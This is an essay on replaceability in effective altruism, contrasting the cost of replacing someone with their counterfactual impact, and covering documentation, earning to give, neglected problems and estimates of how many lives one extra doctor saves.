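# Altruism and replaceability: whether people who want to do good should make themselves replaceable

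## Two meanings of being replaceable

In writing about how to do good, "replaceability" is the question of what would happen to a person's work without that person. It comes up mostly in career choice, but also in volunteering, research and giving. People draw two kinds of advice from it, which seem to conflict. Suppose Nadia and Tom both want to help others as much as they can. Nadia runs the appointments system at a free clinic, and she spends her Friday afternoons writing a manual so thorough that any competent newcomer could take over on Monday. Tom turns down an offer from a well-known charity because forty other people applied and one of them would do the job about as well as he would. Nadia is working hard to become replaceable, while Tom treats being replaceable as a reason to go elsewhere. If both are right, altruists should try to become replaceable and also avoid being replaceable.

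Most of the confusion comes from the word "replaceable". Nadia is lowering her *replacement cost*, which is what others would lose in money, time and quality if they had to get her work done without her. If she left tomorrow with no manual, the clinic might pay for agency staff for three months, patients would miss appointments, and her successor would need half a year to find out why the system sends every reminder twice. Tom is asking whether anyone would do the work if he never took it on. His question comes up before he accepts a role, while replacement cost matters once somebody is in a role and might leave it, fall ill or move up.

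People can be hard to replace for quite different reasons. *Programmer Replacement* (apenwarr, 2006), a programmer's blog post, describes two ways for a programmer to become irreplaceable: writing code that nobody else can understand, or writing code so good that nobody would want to lose its author. A manual makes the obscure code understandable, but it does much less to make an excellent programmer easier to replace.

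Tom's sense of the word is the usual one in effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. An entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, defines a person's replaceability as the degree to which the impact of her role would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. The entry clearly means that the smaller this difference is, the more replaceable she is, although its wording literally implies the reverse. It extends the question to whether another donor would have filled a charity's funding gap, and whether a donor persuaded by a fundraiser would have given anyway.

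Both properties come in degrees, but a table with only two values for each is enough to show that they can come apart.

| | Someone else would have done the work | Nobody else would have done the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Low replacement cost** | One of many applicants for a post, who writes everything down once she has it | The founder of a project nobody else would have started, who leaves a full handbook |
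| **High replacement cost** | One of many applicants for a post, who keeps everything in her head once she has it | The founder of a project nobody else would have started, who leaves no notes |

The disruption a person would cause by leaving is poor evidence of how much difference it made that she came. The founder with the handbook can leave without much disruption, but there would have been no project without her. The applicant who keeps everything in her head is hard to replace after two years, because anyone taking over would face months of confusion. But she may have added very little by taking the post, since her employer had many other good candidates when she was hired.

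The two properties affect each other over time. Before the founder writes her handbook, the project would fold if she left, so each further year that she stays makes a large difference. Once the handbook exists, the project would carry on without her, so a further year of her time adds less. But the handbook doesn't reduce what she achieved by starting the project, and may well increase it, since the project can now outlast her. Nadia and Tom could therefore both be right, and one person could follow both pieces of advice by picking work that nobody else would do and then writing a handbook for it.

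### Direct and counterfactual impact

Two quantities help describe how much difference someone makes. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, gave the standard illustration. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he asked readers to imagine becoming a surgeon and performing 100 life-saving operations.

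The surgeon's *direct impact* is the good that her work visibly produces, which here is 100 lives. But if she had become an architect, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, and most of those patients would have lived anyway. Her *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if she does the work and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the substitute would have saved 95 of the 100. Then, looking only at this hospital,

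counterfactual impact = 100 − 95 = 5 lives.

Todd gave no figure for the substitute, so the 95 is only an illustration, and the surgeon's counterfactual impact depends heavily on it. If the hospital could have found no substitute and no other hospital could have taken the patients, her impact is 100 lives. If the substitute would have saved half of them, it is 50. If the substitute would have saved 98 and the surgeon, who is a little less careful, saves only 96, it is minus 2, because two more people would be alive had she not become a surgeon. The argument shows that counterfactual impact can be much smaller than direct impact, but working out how much smaller in a particular case requires facts about the hospital and the other candidates.

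The same subtraction works over a whole career. In *Replaceability*, the blogger jefftk (2012) imagined a surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, or roughly 4,000 in all. If she retires at 47, her colleagues work somewhat longer hours while the hospital recruits, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so people who would have been her patients. An unusually good surgeon who saves 4,400 people where her replacement would have saved 4,000 has a counterfactual impact of 400 lives, and one who saves 3,600 has an impact of minus 400. He assumed these ten per cent differences rather than measuring them, but he drew a useful distinction from the example, between good that happens because of our choices and good that happens through us but because of other people's choices.

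Often someone else would have done the same thing, but later. Todd made this point about businesses on the podcast EconTalk (2026). In a winner-takes-all market, whoever gets there first captures all of it, but someone else would eventually have built something similar. The winner's counterfactual impact is therefore closer to the value of having the product sooner. Todd thought social media was a very clear case, since so many rival sites competed before one of them won. He also thought that even a slight speed-up is probably significant for a company on the scale of Amazon.

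### Neglectedness, comparative advantage and displacement

*Neglectedness* is how few people and how little money already go to a problem, relative to its size. If thirty neighbours clear the main road after a storm while nobody checks on the two elderly households at the end of the lane, the next volunteer will probably do more good by checking on those households. 80,000 Hours' *The Road Less Travelled* (2012) gave the example of neglected tropical diseases. These diseases rarely affect people in rich countries and tend not to kill, so they drew little attention, even though drug companies were giving the treatments away and distribution cost only 50p per person per year.

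That article more or less equates neglected activities with those that would not happen without the reader. The two usually go together, but neglectedness describes a whole problem, while replaceability depends on whether someone else would do a particular piece of work. A tiny field may have two hundred applicants for its one paid post, and a crowded field may contain a dull, necessary task that everybody has avoided for years.

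A person's *comparative advantage* is the task for which she gives up the least other value compared with the people she could swap with. It need not be the task she does best. Suppose a food bank needs one volunteer at the counter and one in the delivery van. In a morning, Marta can serve 60 households at the counter or 30 by van, and Joe can serve 40 at the counter or 25 by van. Joe should drive, even though he serves more households at the counter and Marta outperforms him at both tasks. Together they help 85 households if Joe drives and 70 if Marta does, because driving instead of working at the counter means 15 fewer households for Joe but 30 fewer for Marta.

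The answer depends on Marta as much as on Joe, and on whether they are willing to coordinate. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* therefore defines a person's comparative advantage as the job with the highest impact once she takes account of the possibility of coordination. If Marta insisted on driving no matter what Joe did, he would do better to stay at the counter.

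*Displacement* is the effect that taking a job has on the person who would otherwise have had it, and on others affected in turn. For example, a student takes the only summer job at a café, so the runner-up works at a garden centre instead. The person the garden centre would have hired then spends the summer at home or finds something better.

The figure of 5 lives for the surgeon leaves out what the rejected candidate does next. Suppose he goes to a second hospital and saves 95 patients, where its next choice would have saved 85. Those ten extra lives also depend on the first surgeon's decision, so the total rises from 5 to 15, before counting what the third surgeon does. If the rejected candidate gives up medicine for something useless, the total stays at 5. It falls below 5 only if he does harm in his new job, or does it worse than the person he displaces would have. 80,000 Hours' *The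 replaceability effect* described this chain for investment banking, and added that a person who turns down the bank will displace somebody wherever she goes instead. It suggests that such effects are probably small in banking because so many people compete for the jobs. A master's thesis by Todd (2012), *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already discussed the chain of replacements, which it calls the "Iteration Effect", and the error of comparing a worker only with the next person in the queue.

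### How the argument spread

The philosopher Will Crouch, who later published as William MacAskill, made the career-choice argument publicly in November 2011 in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford. He wrote that anyone who decides against charity work can assume that "someone else will take your place", whereas a banker's donations would not have happened anyway. He mentioned that more than 40 people had formed a community called 80,000 Hours around such arguments, and the new organisation spread them through 2012, with posts on neglected causes in February and on working in harmful industries in March. The separate idea that it is altruistic to be replaceable appeared on 12 December 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. The pseudonymous contributor who proposed it said a Google search had found nobody who had said so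 before. That may be true of the word "altruistic", but programmers had been discussing how to make themselves easy or hard to replace for years, as apenwarr's note of 2006 shows. MacAskill (2013), *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, later presented the career argument in academic form. The responses listed on the EA Forum include an "alternative view" by Paul Christiano in January 2013 and an economic analysis by Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan in July 2014. In July 2015 Todd apologised on behalf of 80,000 Hours for having at times presented a misleadingly simple version, in which a worker's direct impact typically comes to almost nothing because someone else would have done the job. He worried that this had put some people off jobs in high-impact organisations. The topic has since become a minor one at 80,000 Hours, whose archive has nine items under replaceability, the latest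 from November 2020, compared with 321 under personal fit.

People who have thought about replaceability hold roughly four views. Some say that an altruist should make herself easy to replace by teaching what she knows, writing it down and keeping no useful secrets. Others say that she should look for work that nobody else would do in her place. A third group thinks that people with a shared aim should divide the work by comparative advantage, even when that puts someone in a job that a colleague could do better. A fourth group objects to this style of reasoning because they think there are moral limits to what "someone else would do it" can justify, whether a person offers it as a reason to step aside or as an excuse for taking part in harm.

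## The case for making yourself easy to replace

*Replaceability as a virtue* (2012), by the LessWrong contributor chaosmage, treats an object's replaceability as the inverse of its replacement cost, and says it depends on both the price and the quality of the substitute. For example, a piston for an antique Rolls-Royce is harder to replace than one for a modern car, because somebody has to make it by hand and it still won't quite match the original.

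The post then turns to an employee, Anne, who manages the central database of Beth's company. Only Anne has access to the database, the skill to run it and an understanding of how it works. She can document it thoroughly, use standard methods and keep proper backups, so that a newcomer could soon take over. Or she can explain nothing and fill it with odd, fragile workarounds that would take a successor months to master. An obscure database makes Anne difficult to dismiss and helps her when she asks for a rise. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

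1. Anne can raise or lower her own replacement cost by the way she works.
2. Anne gains from a high replacement cost, because it brings her a longer job and a better salary.
3. Beth bears the replacement cost, so she gains when it is low.
4. Therefore, when Anne lowers her replacement cost, she benefits Beth at her own expense.
5. Benefiting others at one's own expense is altruistic, and an altruist should do what is altruistic.
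6. Therefore, if Anne is an altruist, she should lower her replacement cost.

chaosmage then extends the conclusion beyond work. When people die, those around them lose whatever they could do and whatever only they knew. An altruist should therefore teach her valuable skills, keep no secrets that others would need, and leave a good will. The post also recommends living as long as possible and signing up for cryonics, which means having one's body frozen in the hope of later revival. These two fit the argument badly. A long life postpones the replacement cost without reducing it, and may even increase it if others come to depend on her more each year.

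chaosmage supports the extension partly by imagining futures in which people can leave behind convincing software models, or even living copies, of themselves. chaosmage thinks that refusing to do so would then seem selfish, and infers from this and from Anne's case that replaceability is already altruistic. One office and an imagined future are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. chaosmage also concedes that people have only ever been replaceable in very specific functions. A will, for example, can spare a widow months of paperwork, but it doesn't otherwise replace her husband. The argument is best read as a claim about functions such as paperwork, passwords, skills, and knowing where things are.

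### Does Anne really lose by it?

Step 2 is open to doubt. In *always be quitting* (2021), a software engineer argues that indispensable people get stuck. They can't take proper holidays or move to more interesting work, and they become unnecessary when the job does. A commenter on chaosmage's post likewise reported that people who can make themselves replaceable tend to be more valuable to an organisation and more secure in their jobs. Both speak from experience and offer no data, but the mechanism is plausible, because a manager can't easily promote the only person who understands the database.

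If Anne gains by documenting her work, step 4 is false as it stands, but the argument doesn't need her to lose anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pure altruism, acting with no self-interested motive, from self-sacrifice, which involves some loss. If a man is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that someone else can have it, he acts from pure altruism and gives up nothing. Anne could write her manual from the same motive. But if the manual benefits Anne as well as Beth, good career advice might be enough to get it written, without any appeal to virtue.

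Another commenter compared Anne's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. If every employee keeps her knowledge to herself, each is harder to dismiss, but the company works badly and may fail, and then they all lose their jobs. On this view, Anne also has a selfish reason to cooperate, though it is weak in a large firm, where her documentation hardly affects whether the firm survives.

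A more sarcastic commenter thought management should solve the whole problem. If Anne's documentation would save the company a lot of money, Beth could pay her a share of the savings. The commenter added that if Anne has a duty to ignore her own interests for the company's sake, she should presumably also ask for the lowest legal salary and sell a kidney to help its finances. The kidney example shows that step 5 needs a limit, since few people think altruists must accept any loss for any gain to others. With that limit, the argument still covers cases where a small effort by Anne saves other people a great deal of trouble. Paying her is also a good solution, and it would get the database documented even if Anne were not an altruist.

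Anne might also plan to donate her extra salary. One commenter asked about somebody who makes himself irreplaceable, earns more as a result, and donates the difference to reducing the risk of human extinction. If he earns more because he is unusually good at his job, chaosmage's argument is no reason for him to stop. If he earns more by holding a database hostage, his pay rise moves money from his employer to a charity, but the muddle he creates wastes months of somebody's time, and he gets the money by something close to extortion.

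### Teaching as a way to get more done

The argument so far has been that people who make themselves replaceable spare others trouble. A more ambitious argument is that they also get more done. Someone who trains others contributes through their work as well as her own, and once they can handle the routine tasks, she is free for harder ones. A commenter on chaosmage's post gave the example of a surgeon who teaches her colleagues simple operations so that she has time for difficult ones that need her experience. Another accepted that people who share everything they know may lose their jobs as a result, and advised them to find a field where the work never ends.

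A small model shows when this works. Ruth repairs wheelchairs for a charity, and she is wondering whether to run a course. Count everything in hours of Ruth's repair work, so that one such hour is worth 1. Then

net gain = N × H × (q × w − v) − T − L × v,

where

- N is the number of trainees who go on to do repairs, and H is the hours that each of them puts in;
- q is the amount of repair work a trainee gets through in an hour, compared with Ruth;
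- v is the value of an hour of whatever the trainees would otherwise have been doing;
- T is the hours Ruth spends preparing and teaching, and L is the total hours the trainees spend in class;
- w is the value of an hour of the work that the training makes room for.

If broken wheelchairs are piling up, the trainees repair more of them, and w is 1. If Ruth already keeps up with the repairs, the trainees take over some of hers, and w depends on what she does with the time she saves.

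Suppose that Ruth spends 40 hours on the course and five people attend for 20 hours each. Three of them go on to do 100 hours of repairs over the next year. They work at three-quarters of Ruth's speed, and they would otherwise have been sorting donated clothes, which is worth a quarter as much per hour as Ruth's repairs. With wheelchairs waiting,

net gain = 300 × (0.75 × 1 − 0.25) − 40 − 100 × 0.25 = 85 hours.

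Ruth has given up a week of repairs, and the charity has got back about three weeks' worth. But this gain could easily become a loss. If only one trainee sticks with it, the course loses 15 hours. If the trainees would otherwise have been doing something worth 0.6 an hour, it loses 55. In the worst case, no wheelchairs are waiting and Ruth has nothing else useful to do. The trainees then simply do her work for her, and the charity is 140 hours worse off. If she instead moves on to building seats for children whom no standard chair fits, and that work is worth 1.5 an hour, the gain is nearly 200 hours. With these figures, and three trainees, teaching is worthwhile as long as the work it makes room for is worth more than about 0.62 an hour.

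The model covers only one year. A trainee who carries on for a second year needs no second course, so even the class that produced just one repairer would be 35 hours ahead by the end of that year. Some trainees will teach others, and repairs will continue when Ruth is ill. However, the trainees might have learned from somebody else a few months later, in which case Ruth has only brought their work forward. Teaching also takes up Ruth's time before the trainees can repair anything, so if a flood has just left thirty people without wheelchairs, she should repair chairs this week and teach next month.

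### Skill and obstruction

Several commenters pointed out that becoming better at a job usually makes a person harder to replace. If Anne were a surgeon, she would become harder to replace each time her surgery improved, and nobody thinks she should operate worse. Another commenter imagined a useful skill that only five people on Earth have. When ten more people learn it, the original five become easier to replace and the ten newcomers harder, but all of this is good for everyone else. Another argued that humanity would not have benefited if Einstein or Leonardo da Vinci had held back to stay replaceable.

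The best reply is to distinguish being hard to replace through skill from being hard to replace through obstruction, much as apenwarr did for programmers. How hard someone is to replace depends partly on the gap between how well the work goes with her and how well it goes without her. Skill widens that gap by improving the work while she is there, whereas obstruction widens it by making things worse after she leaves. Some invented figures for the monthly value of Anne's work illustrate this.

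| What Anne does | Value while she is there | Value after she leaves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works competently and keeps ordinary notes | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Becomes much more skilled | 130 | 80 | 50 |
| Makes the database obscure | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Teaches a colleague | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Does the job badly | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The skilled Anne and the obstructive Anne are about equally hard to replace. But when the skilled Anne leaves, Beth is no worse off than if ordinary Anne had left, and until then Beth is much better off. An altruist should want high numbers in both "value" columns. If Anne cared only about shrinking the gap between them, she could do the job badly, which would make her perfectly replaceable but useless. One commenter acknowledged that the most replaceable person is also the most superfluous. This objection defeats the advice to be as replaceable as possible, but not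 the advice to teach, write things down and share what others need to know, all of which raise the value of the work after she leaves.

It isn't always obvious which kind of difficulty one is looking at. A commenter on chaosmage's post complained that experts often insist their subject takes years to understand, when they have an interest in other people not understanding it. That is surely true of some experts, but some subjects do take years. In the comments on *The bittersweetness of replaceability* (Rieber, 2015), an EA Forum post, a doctor mentioned the medical profession's boast that it works towards its own obsolescence. Another reader retorted that doctors live off artificial scarcity, since patients must pay for a visit just to get permission to buy a drug. The doctor answered that prescribers choose the right drug more often than even well-informed laypeople do, and that publicly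 funded health services have to pay for the mistakes. Prescribing rules mostly protect a skill if the doctor is right, but resemble Anne's workarounds if the critic is. The only way to settle the matter is to find out how well patients would do without the rules.

### Is replaceability only a by-product?

Even commenters who approved of everything chaosmage recommends doubted the explanation. Good documentation helps new colleagues get started, saves people from interrupting each other, and helps Anne resume a task after five months on something else. On this view, Anne does her job better by documenting her database than by obscuring it, and becoming easier to replace is a side effect. Teaching people a useful skill is altruistic whether or not it makes the teacher replaceable.

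This objection is right about most of the examples, including Anne's documentation and Ruth's course, which would help even if Anne and Ruth never left. But a will is of little use until its author dies, and a sealed envelope of passwords in the office safe is of little use until its owner is gone. These things are good almost entirely because they make somebody easier to replace. A single name for the whole group is also somewhat useful, as the commenter who made the objection most clearly readily granted. People have a selfish motive to neglect these tasks, and they rarely admit it to themselves. Anne may sincerely believe she is too busy to write a manual, and a good way to check is to ask what would happen if she left on Friday.

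### When documentation pays

Becoming replaceable also takes time that you could spend on something else. One commenter objected that chaosmage's conclusion does not follow, because making yourself replaceable could be altruistic and still matter less than other good things you might do, such as learning a rare skill. The objection holds against step 5 as I stated it above, so that step should include the qualification "other things being equal".

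 An altruist then has a reason to lower her replacement cost, and how strong it is depends on what it would take.

Making yourself easy to replace can take more work than it is worth. One commenter's music collection played only on an old program with special plugins. Reinstalling them took him 15 minutes every five years or so, when he bought a new computer, while converting the collection to a standard format would take a week. If that means 40 hours, converting would save him time only after 800 years, unless someone else had to take over the collection. Commenters also discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. If a bus hit him, his readers would want his unfinished ideas to be in a tidy file. But one commenter thought that keeping the ideas in his head might make him much more productive, and trusted him to judge the trade-off.

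Another commenter put numbers on Anne's case. Suppose her documentation takes up $500 worth of her time each month, the risk of losing her in any given month is 2%, and replacing her without documentation costs $10,000. The expected saving is

0.02 × $10,000 = $200 a month,

so the company loses $300 a month by having her write it. Documentation would break even if the monthly risk were 5%, or if replacing her cost $25,000. The same result appears over her whole time in the job. With a steady 2% risk each month, Anne stays for 50 months on average, so the company would spend about $25,000 to avoid a single bill of $10,000.

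The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out a good deal, some of which weakens the case for documentation. It assumes that good notes would remove the whole replacement cost, but Beth would still have to advertise, interview and train. If notes removed only 60% of that cost, the saving would fall to $120 a month. The calculation also treats every departure as sudden. An employee who gives a month's notice can write much of the manual in that month, so the main risk is that Anne falls ill, dies or leaves without notice.

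The calculation also leaves out some points in favor of documentation. Most of the work comes at the start. If Anne spent $500 a month for six months and $50 a month after that, the notes would then save a net $150 a month and repay the initial $3,000 in another 20 months, well within her expected stay. Documentation also has benefits while Anne is still there, such as letting her take a holiday or helping a new colleague. If those benefits were worth $300 a month, the original plan would break even with no change in the risk. And Beth may already be paying Anne more because there is no manual, since Anne can push for a higher salary as long as replacing her would cost more.

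The $10,000 covers only Beth's bill. For an altruist, its most important omission is the harm to people outside the company. If Anne's database held the appointments for Nadia's clinic, much of the harm would fall on patients who missed their treatment, and it would not appear in the accounts. A small organisation might also close if it lost its only expert, which an average figure can easily hide. Programmers call the number of people whose departure would stall a project its truck factor, and for Beth's database it is one.

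The commenter concluded that the manager should decide, because Anne doesn't know all the relevant numbers. But Beth doesn't know them all either, since the cost of replacing Anne depends on how tangled the database is, and only Anne knows that. An honest estimate from Anne may help Beth more than the first chapter of the manual.

### Being glad to be unnecessary

Suppose the surgeon who saves 100 lives, and whose substitute would have saved 95, learns that there is no substitute after all. Her counterfactual impact rises from 5 lives to 100, but her patients are no better off. The same 100 people survive while she works, and if she breaks her wrist, all of them die instead of five. An impartial altruist, who wants people to do well and doesn't mind who helps them, should hope that the substitute exists, even though this makes her own counterfactual impact much smaller.

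C. S. Lewis (1963), in *The Four Loves*, made a similar point about parents and teachers. We feed children so that they will soon be able to feed themselves, and teach people so that they will soon not need our teaching. "We must aim at making ourselves superfluous", he wrote. He thought that our instinct to give makes this hard, because it leads us to want for others only the good that we can provide ourselves. He thought we also need a higher kind of love, in which we want their good "from whatever source that good comes". Dr Quartz, a character in the book, works hard to make his pupils think independently, but he can't bear it when they disagree with him, and from then on he is always busy when they call. Another character, Mrs Fidget, wears herself out doing her family's washing while they beg her to send it to a laundry, and if she stopped, she would have to face the fact that they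 don't need her.

Economists make a similar distinction. A pure altruist cares only about what a charity achieves, so a dollar from somebody else is as good to her as a dollar of her own. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, allowed for donors who also enjoy giving, a motive known as "warm glow". If the government takes a dollar from a donor in tax and gives it to the charity, a pure altruist should cut her own gift by a full dollar, because the charity gets the same amount either way. A donor who also wants the warm glow should cut her gift by less.

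Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie tested this with real gifts in *Why Do People Give?* (2017). They matched each participant with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire, and let the participant pay for books that the American Red Cross would deliver. The only other donor was a foundation that gave a fixed sum towards the books, so the experiment controlled exactly how much others had given. When the foundation's gift was small, participants behaved almost like pure altruists, cutting their own gifts nearly dollar for dollar as the foundation gave more. When its gift was already large, they cut theirs by less. The paper concludes that people on average are moved by both altruism and warm glow, and that warm glow counts for more as the need is better met. So people may care most about doing the good themselves when others are already doing most of it. This suggests that few people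 will find it easy to be glad, though it doesn't refute the argument for being glad, which concerns what an impartial altruist should want.

Rieber didn't. She had planned to save lives by researching infectious diseases, and called her first encounter with replaceability a "gut punch". She thought that, at best, she would win a research post that somebody about equally good would otherwise have had, and she became deeply depressed while finishing a degree that no longer seemed useful to her. The doctor in the comments saw the same facts more cheerfully. He thought that if the fate of thousands of people depended on one person's behaviour or bank balance, something would already have gone badly wrong with the world. A good hospital shouldn't make its patients depend on heroes, because heroes are rare. He found optimism about the world much more comforting than optimism about his own impact.

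In *Log-normal lamentations*, Gregory Lewis (2015) described how being outdone feels to somebody who has given about £15,000 to charity and knows people who have given ten times as much. Their larger gifts don't make his worth less, since the children he paid to treat for worms are just as healthy. Research can be more disappointing. If a researcher spent years on a malaria vaccine and another laboratory found one first, her work might turn out to have achieved nothing. Lewis didn't know how to prevent the disappointment, but suggested that people should care less about their standing among their peers and more about doing the most good. The researcher should still be delighted that there is a vaccine, and she can now take her skills to a disease that nobody is working on.

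## The case for doing what no one else would do

The rival advice is that altruists should look for work that nobody would do in their place, such as studying a disease that nobody else is studying. MacAskill defended this advice on philosophical grounds, although the work he had in mind was earning money and giving it away.

MacAskill's example is a graduate called Sophie, who has two job offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job at $150,000, give away $100,000 and live on the same $50,000. Suppose she would save ten lives a week as a doctor, and the charity's next choice would save nine. By taking the charity job, she would save one extra life a week. Somebody else would have filled the lucrative job too, but that person would probably have given very little to charity, so nearly all of Sophie's donations are extra.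 MacAskill concluded that people like Sophie typically have more altruistic reason to earn and give than to work for a charity, as long as the lucrative job is morally innocuous. He also defended taking some jobs that are not innocuous. He left open whether people like Sophie have a duty to earn and give.

MacAskill added three other arguments for giving. Sophie's donations could pay for both a doctor in her place and another worker. She can also give to the best charity in the world even if it would not hire her, and he cited an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median programme. And if she later learns that a different cause matters more, she can redirect her donations much more easily than she could retrain.

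MacAskill then guessed, conservatively in his view, how much more good a typical graduate could do by giving. She could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, while half the good done in her charity job would have happened without her:

(2 × 10) ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 40.

Replaceability only doubles the advantage of giving here. If the charity could find nobody else, the 0.5 would become 1 and giving would still be 20 times better. If Sophie's substitute would save nine lives for every ten of hers, the 0.5 would become 0.1 and giving would be 200 times better. 80,000 Hours later called replaceability a relatively weak argument for earning to give, partly because it is hard to know what an employer would have done otherwise.

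### How solid is the factor of 40?

Sophie can fund two workers as good as she is only if they will accept $50,000 each. But if she can earn $150,000, people of her ability presumably can too. Christiano (2013), in rough draft notes on earning to give, asked why such people would seriously consider a job that pays several times less. He answered that good researchers usually accept low pay because they love research, and that he had seen many people turn down double the salary or more for work they enjoyed. A charity can therefore hire able people for less than the market rate, but only if they want the job. Sophie's $100,000 would pay for one and a third people like her if they will work for half of what they could earn elsewhere, but only two-thirds of one if they insist on the full market rate.

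Christiano also thought it was hard to pay people to do good work on something they don't care about. People who care about a project work harder in ways that a manager can't check, and are more creative and flexible. He added that a worker who gets two-thirds as much done may be worth much less than two-thirds as much, because she takes just as long to train and manage. He tentatively recommended direct work to people who can't tell what their strengths are.

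Sophie's salary is uncertain as well. A few very high earners pull up the average in lucrative careers, and MacAskill granted that the gap between typical earnings might be smaller than threefold. She might also fail to get the job, burn out, or pick up her colleagues' tastes and stop giving. He suggested that she announce her plans publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed. If she has an even chance of giving as planned and otherwise gives nothing, she pays for one worker in expectation instead of two. MacAskill's calculation also doesn't subtract what would have happened anyway from the work of the people she pays for, though it does for Sophie's own work at the charity. If they would otherwise have done half as much good at some other charity, paying for two workers again adds only as much good as one.

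The factor of ten depends on which organisation has offered Sophie a job. If she is willing to spend her evenings finding the best charity to fund, she could also apply to work there, and if it hires her, the factor falls to one. Her donations may be replaceable too. Rieber had sometimes given to organisations within effective altruism and felt a twinge of regret when they quickly reached their funding goals. If another donor would have filled the gap, Rieber's gift only freed that donor's money for something else. A commenter on her essay answered that even if there are few chances to save a life for $3,000, there should be many at $10,000, which is still far cheaper than saving one in a rich country.

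MacAskill's ratio of 40 is the product of three factors, so errors in them compound. Halving the number of workers, the advantage of the better charity and the allowance for replaceability reduces the ratio to 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, which still clearly favours giving. But if the best charity offers Sophie a job and her donations would hire only two-thirds of an equally good worker, the ratio is 0.67 × 1 × 2, or about 1.3, and she might as well choose the work she would enjoy.

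### Diminishing returns

The argument for neglected problems rests on diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra worker to add less than the one before. People generally do the most useful tasks first, so those who arrive later find less useful ones left. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 volunteers who help children to read and 10 who help adults. Suppose also that the good done by n volunteers follows a logarithmic curve,

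G(n) = k × ln(n),

where k reflects how much is at stake and ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount, about 0.69k. Going from 10 volunteers to 20 does as much good as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The nth volunteer adds

k × ln(n) − k × ln(n − 1), which is roughly k ÷ n.

If k is 100, the tenth volunteer adds about 10.5 units of good, the hundredth about 1, and the thousandth about 0.1. The next volunteer in the town should therefore help adults, unless children's reading matters about a hundred times as much. The definition of neglectedness therefore compares the number of people working on a problem with the problem's size, so a huge problem can be neglected even if many people work on it.

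On EconTalk, Todd put the number of people in climate jobs at around ten million and the number working on dangers such as engineered pandemics and the loss of control over AI in the thousands, though he said exact figures were hard to get. He expected the most neglected problems to be abstract ones that stir little emotion, since society isn't already handling those. If the stakes were equal and returns were logarithmic, the next person would add a thousand times as much in a field with a thousandth as many people.

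However, the logarithmic curve is a convenient assumption, and real problems may not follow it. It implies that a single volunteer does no good, so it doesn't describe the very beginning of work on a problem. Returns can also rise before they fall. If a lifeboat needs six rowers, the first five volunteers can't save anyone until a sixth joins. Similarly, the second person to work on a problem may achieve little unless others follow.

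### How many lives does one more doctor save?

Medicine is the profession in which people have tried hardest to quantify replaceability. *Docs Not So Helpful*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, repeats its author's 2006 warning that a doctor provides services of great value but "cannot take full credit for this value". In *How many lives does a doctor save?*, Gregory Lewis (2015) tried to work out how much credit a British doctor can take, and began with an estimate for the average doctor that he had first published in 2012. According to an inventory of treatments for common diseases, medicine accounts for 5 to 5.5 years of the life expectancy gained since 1900, minus 0.5 to 1 year lost to illnesses that medicine itself causes. Relief from disability added the equivalent of another 2.5 years, for a total of about seven healthy years per person. Multiplying by the population and dividing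 by the number of doctors gave roughly 2,600 healthy years for each doctor's career, or about 90 lives.

One *more* doctor adds much less. Lewis estimated how much less in three ways:

- He fitted a curve to life expectancy and doctors per head across the world's countries, which gave 950 healthy years per career.
- He ran a regression on wealthier countries that also included income and health spending, which gave 670.
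- He fitted a curve to the World Health Organization's figures on ill health, which gave 645.

He settled on 760, or about 25 lives. Todd, who wrote the part on replacement, lowered this to 600, or about 20 lives, to account for how an extra applicant affects the number and quality of doctors.

Lewis put a 95% confidence interval of 600 to 920 around his figure of 760. That is much too narrow, because his own regression was consistent with extra doctors in wealthy countries making no difference. He had also tried a simpler method. Britain's National Health Service will pay up to about £25,000 for a healthy year, so if it spends equally well on doctors, a salary of £70,000 a year buys about 120 healthy years over a career, or four lives. Lewis set this estimate aside because he doubted that the service can move money so freely between salaries and treatments. But his later estimates were much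 closer to four lives than to 25.

He redid the whole calculation in 2023. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, the average doctor saves about 70 lives. For one more doctor, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* uses DALYs (disability-adjusted life years), which measure healthy life lost to illness and early death. Lewis fitted this curve to data from many countries:

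DALYs per 100,000 people = 500,000 ÷ (8.96 + doctors per 100,000) + 25,060.

(His footnote has 50,000, but only 500,000 reproduces his results.) With Britain's 300 doctors per 100,000 people, the curve gives 26,678 DALYs a year, which falls to 26,673 with 301 doctors. The extra doctor therefore prevents the loss of about 5 healthy years annually, or 200 over a 40-year career, which is about seven lives if 30 healthy years count as one life.

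Richer countries have more doctors, but they also have better food, schools and sewers. When Lewis controlled for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the effect fell by half, to about three lives, and was no longer statistically significant. He then allowed for the nurses and other staff who help save those lives, and for the other applicant who would have taken the place at medical school. He thought each adjustment should at least halve the estimate and ended with "maybe one or two" lives, although halving three twice leaves slightly less than one.

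| | First estimate (2012) | Update (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 90 lives | 70 lives |
| One more doctor | 25 lives | 7 lives, or about 3 after controlling for wealth and other factors |
| After the remaining adjustments | 20 lives | 1 or 2 lives |

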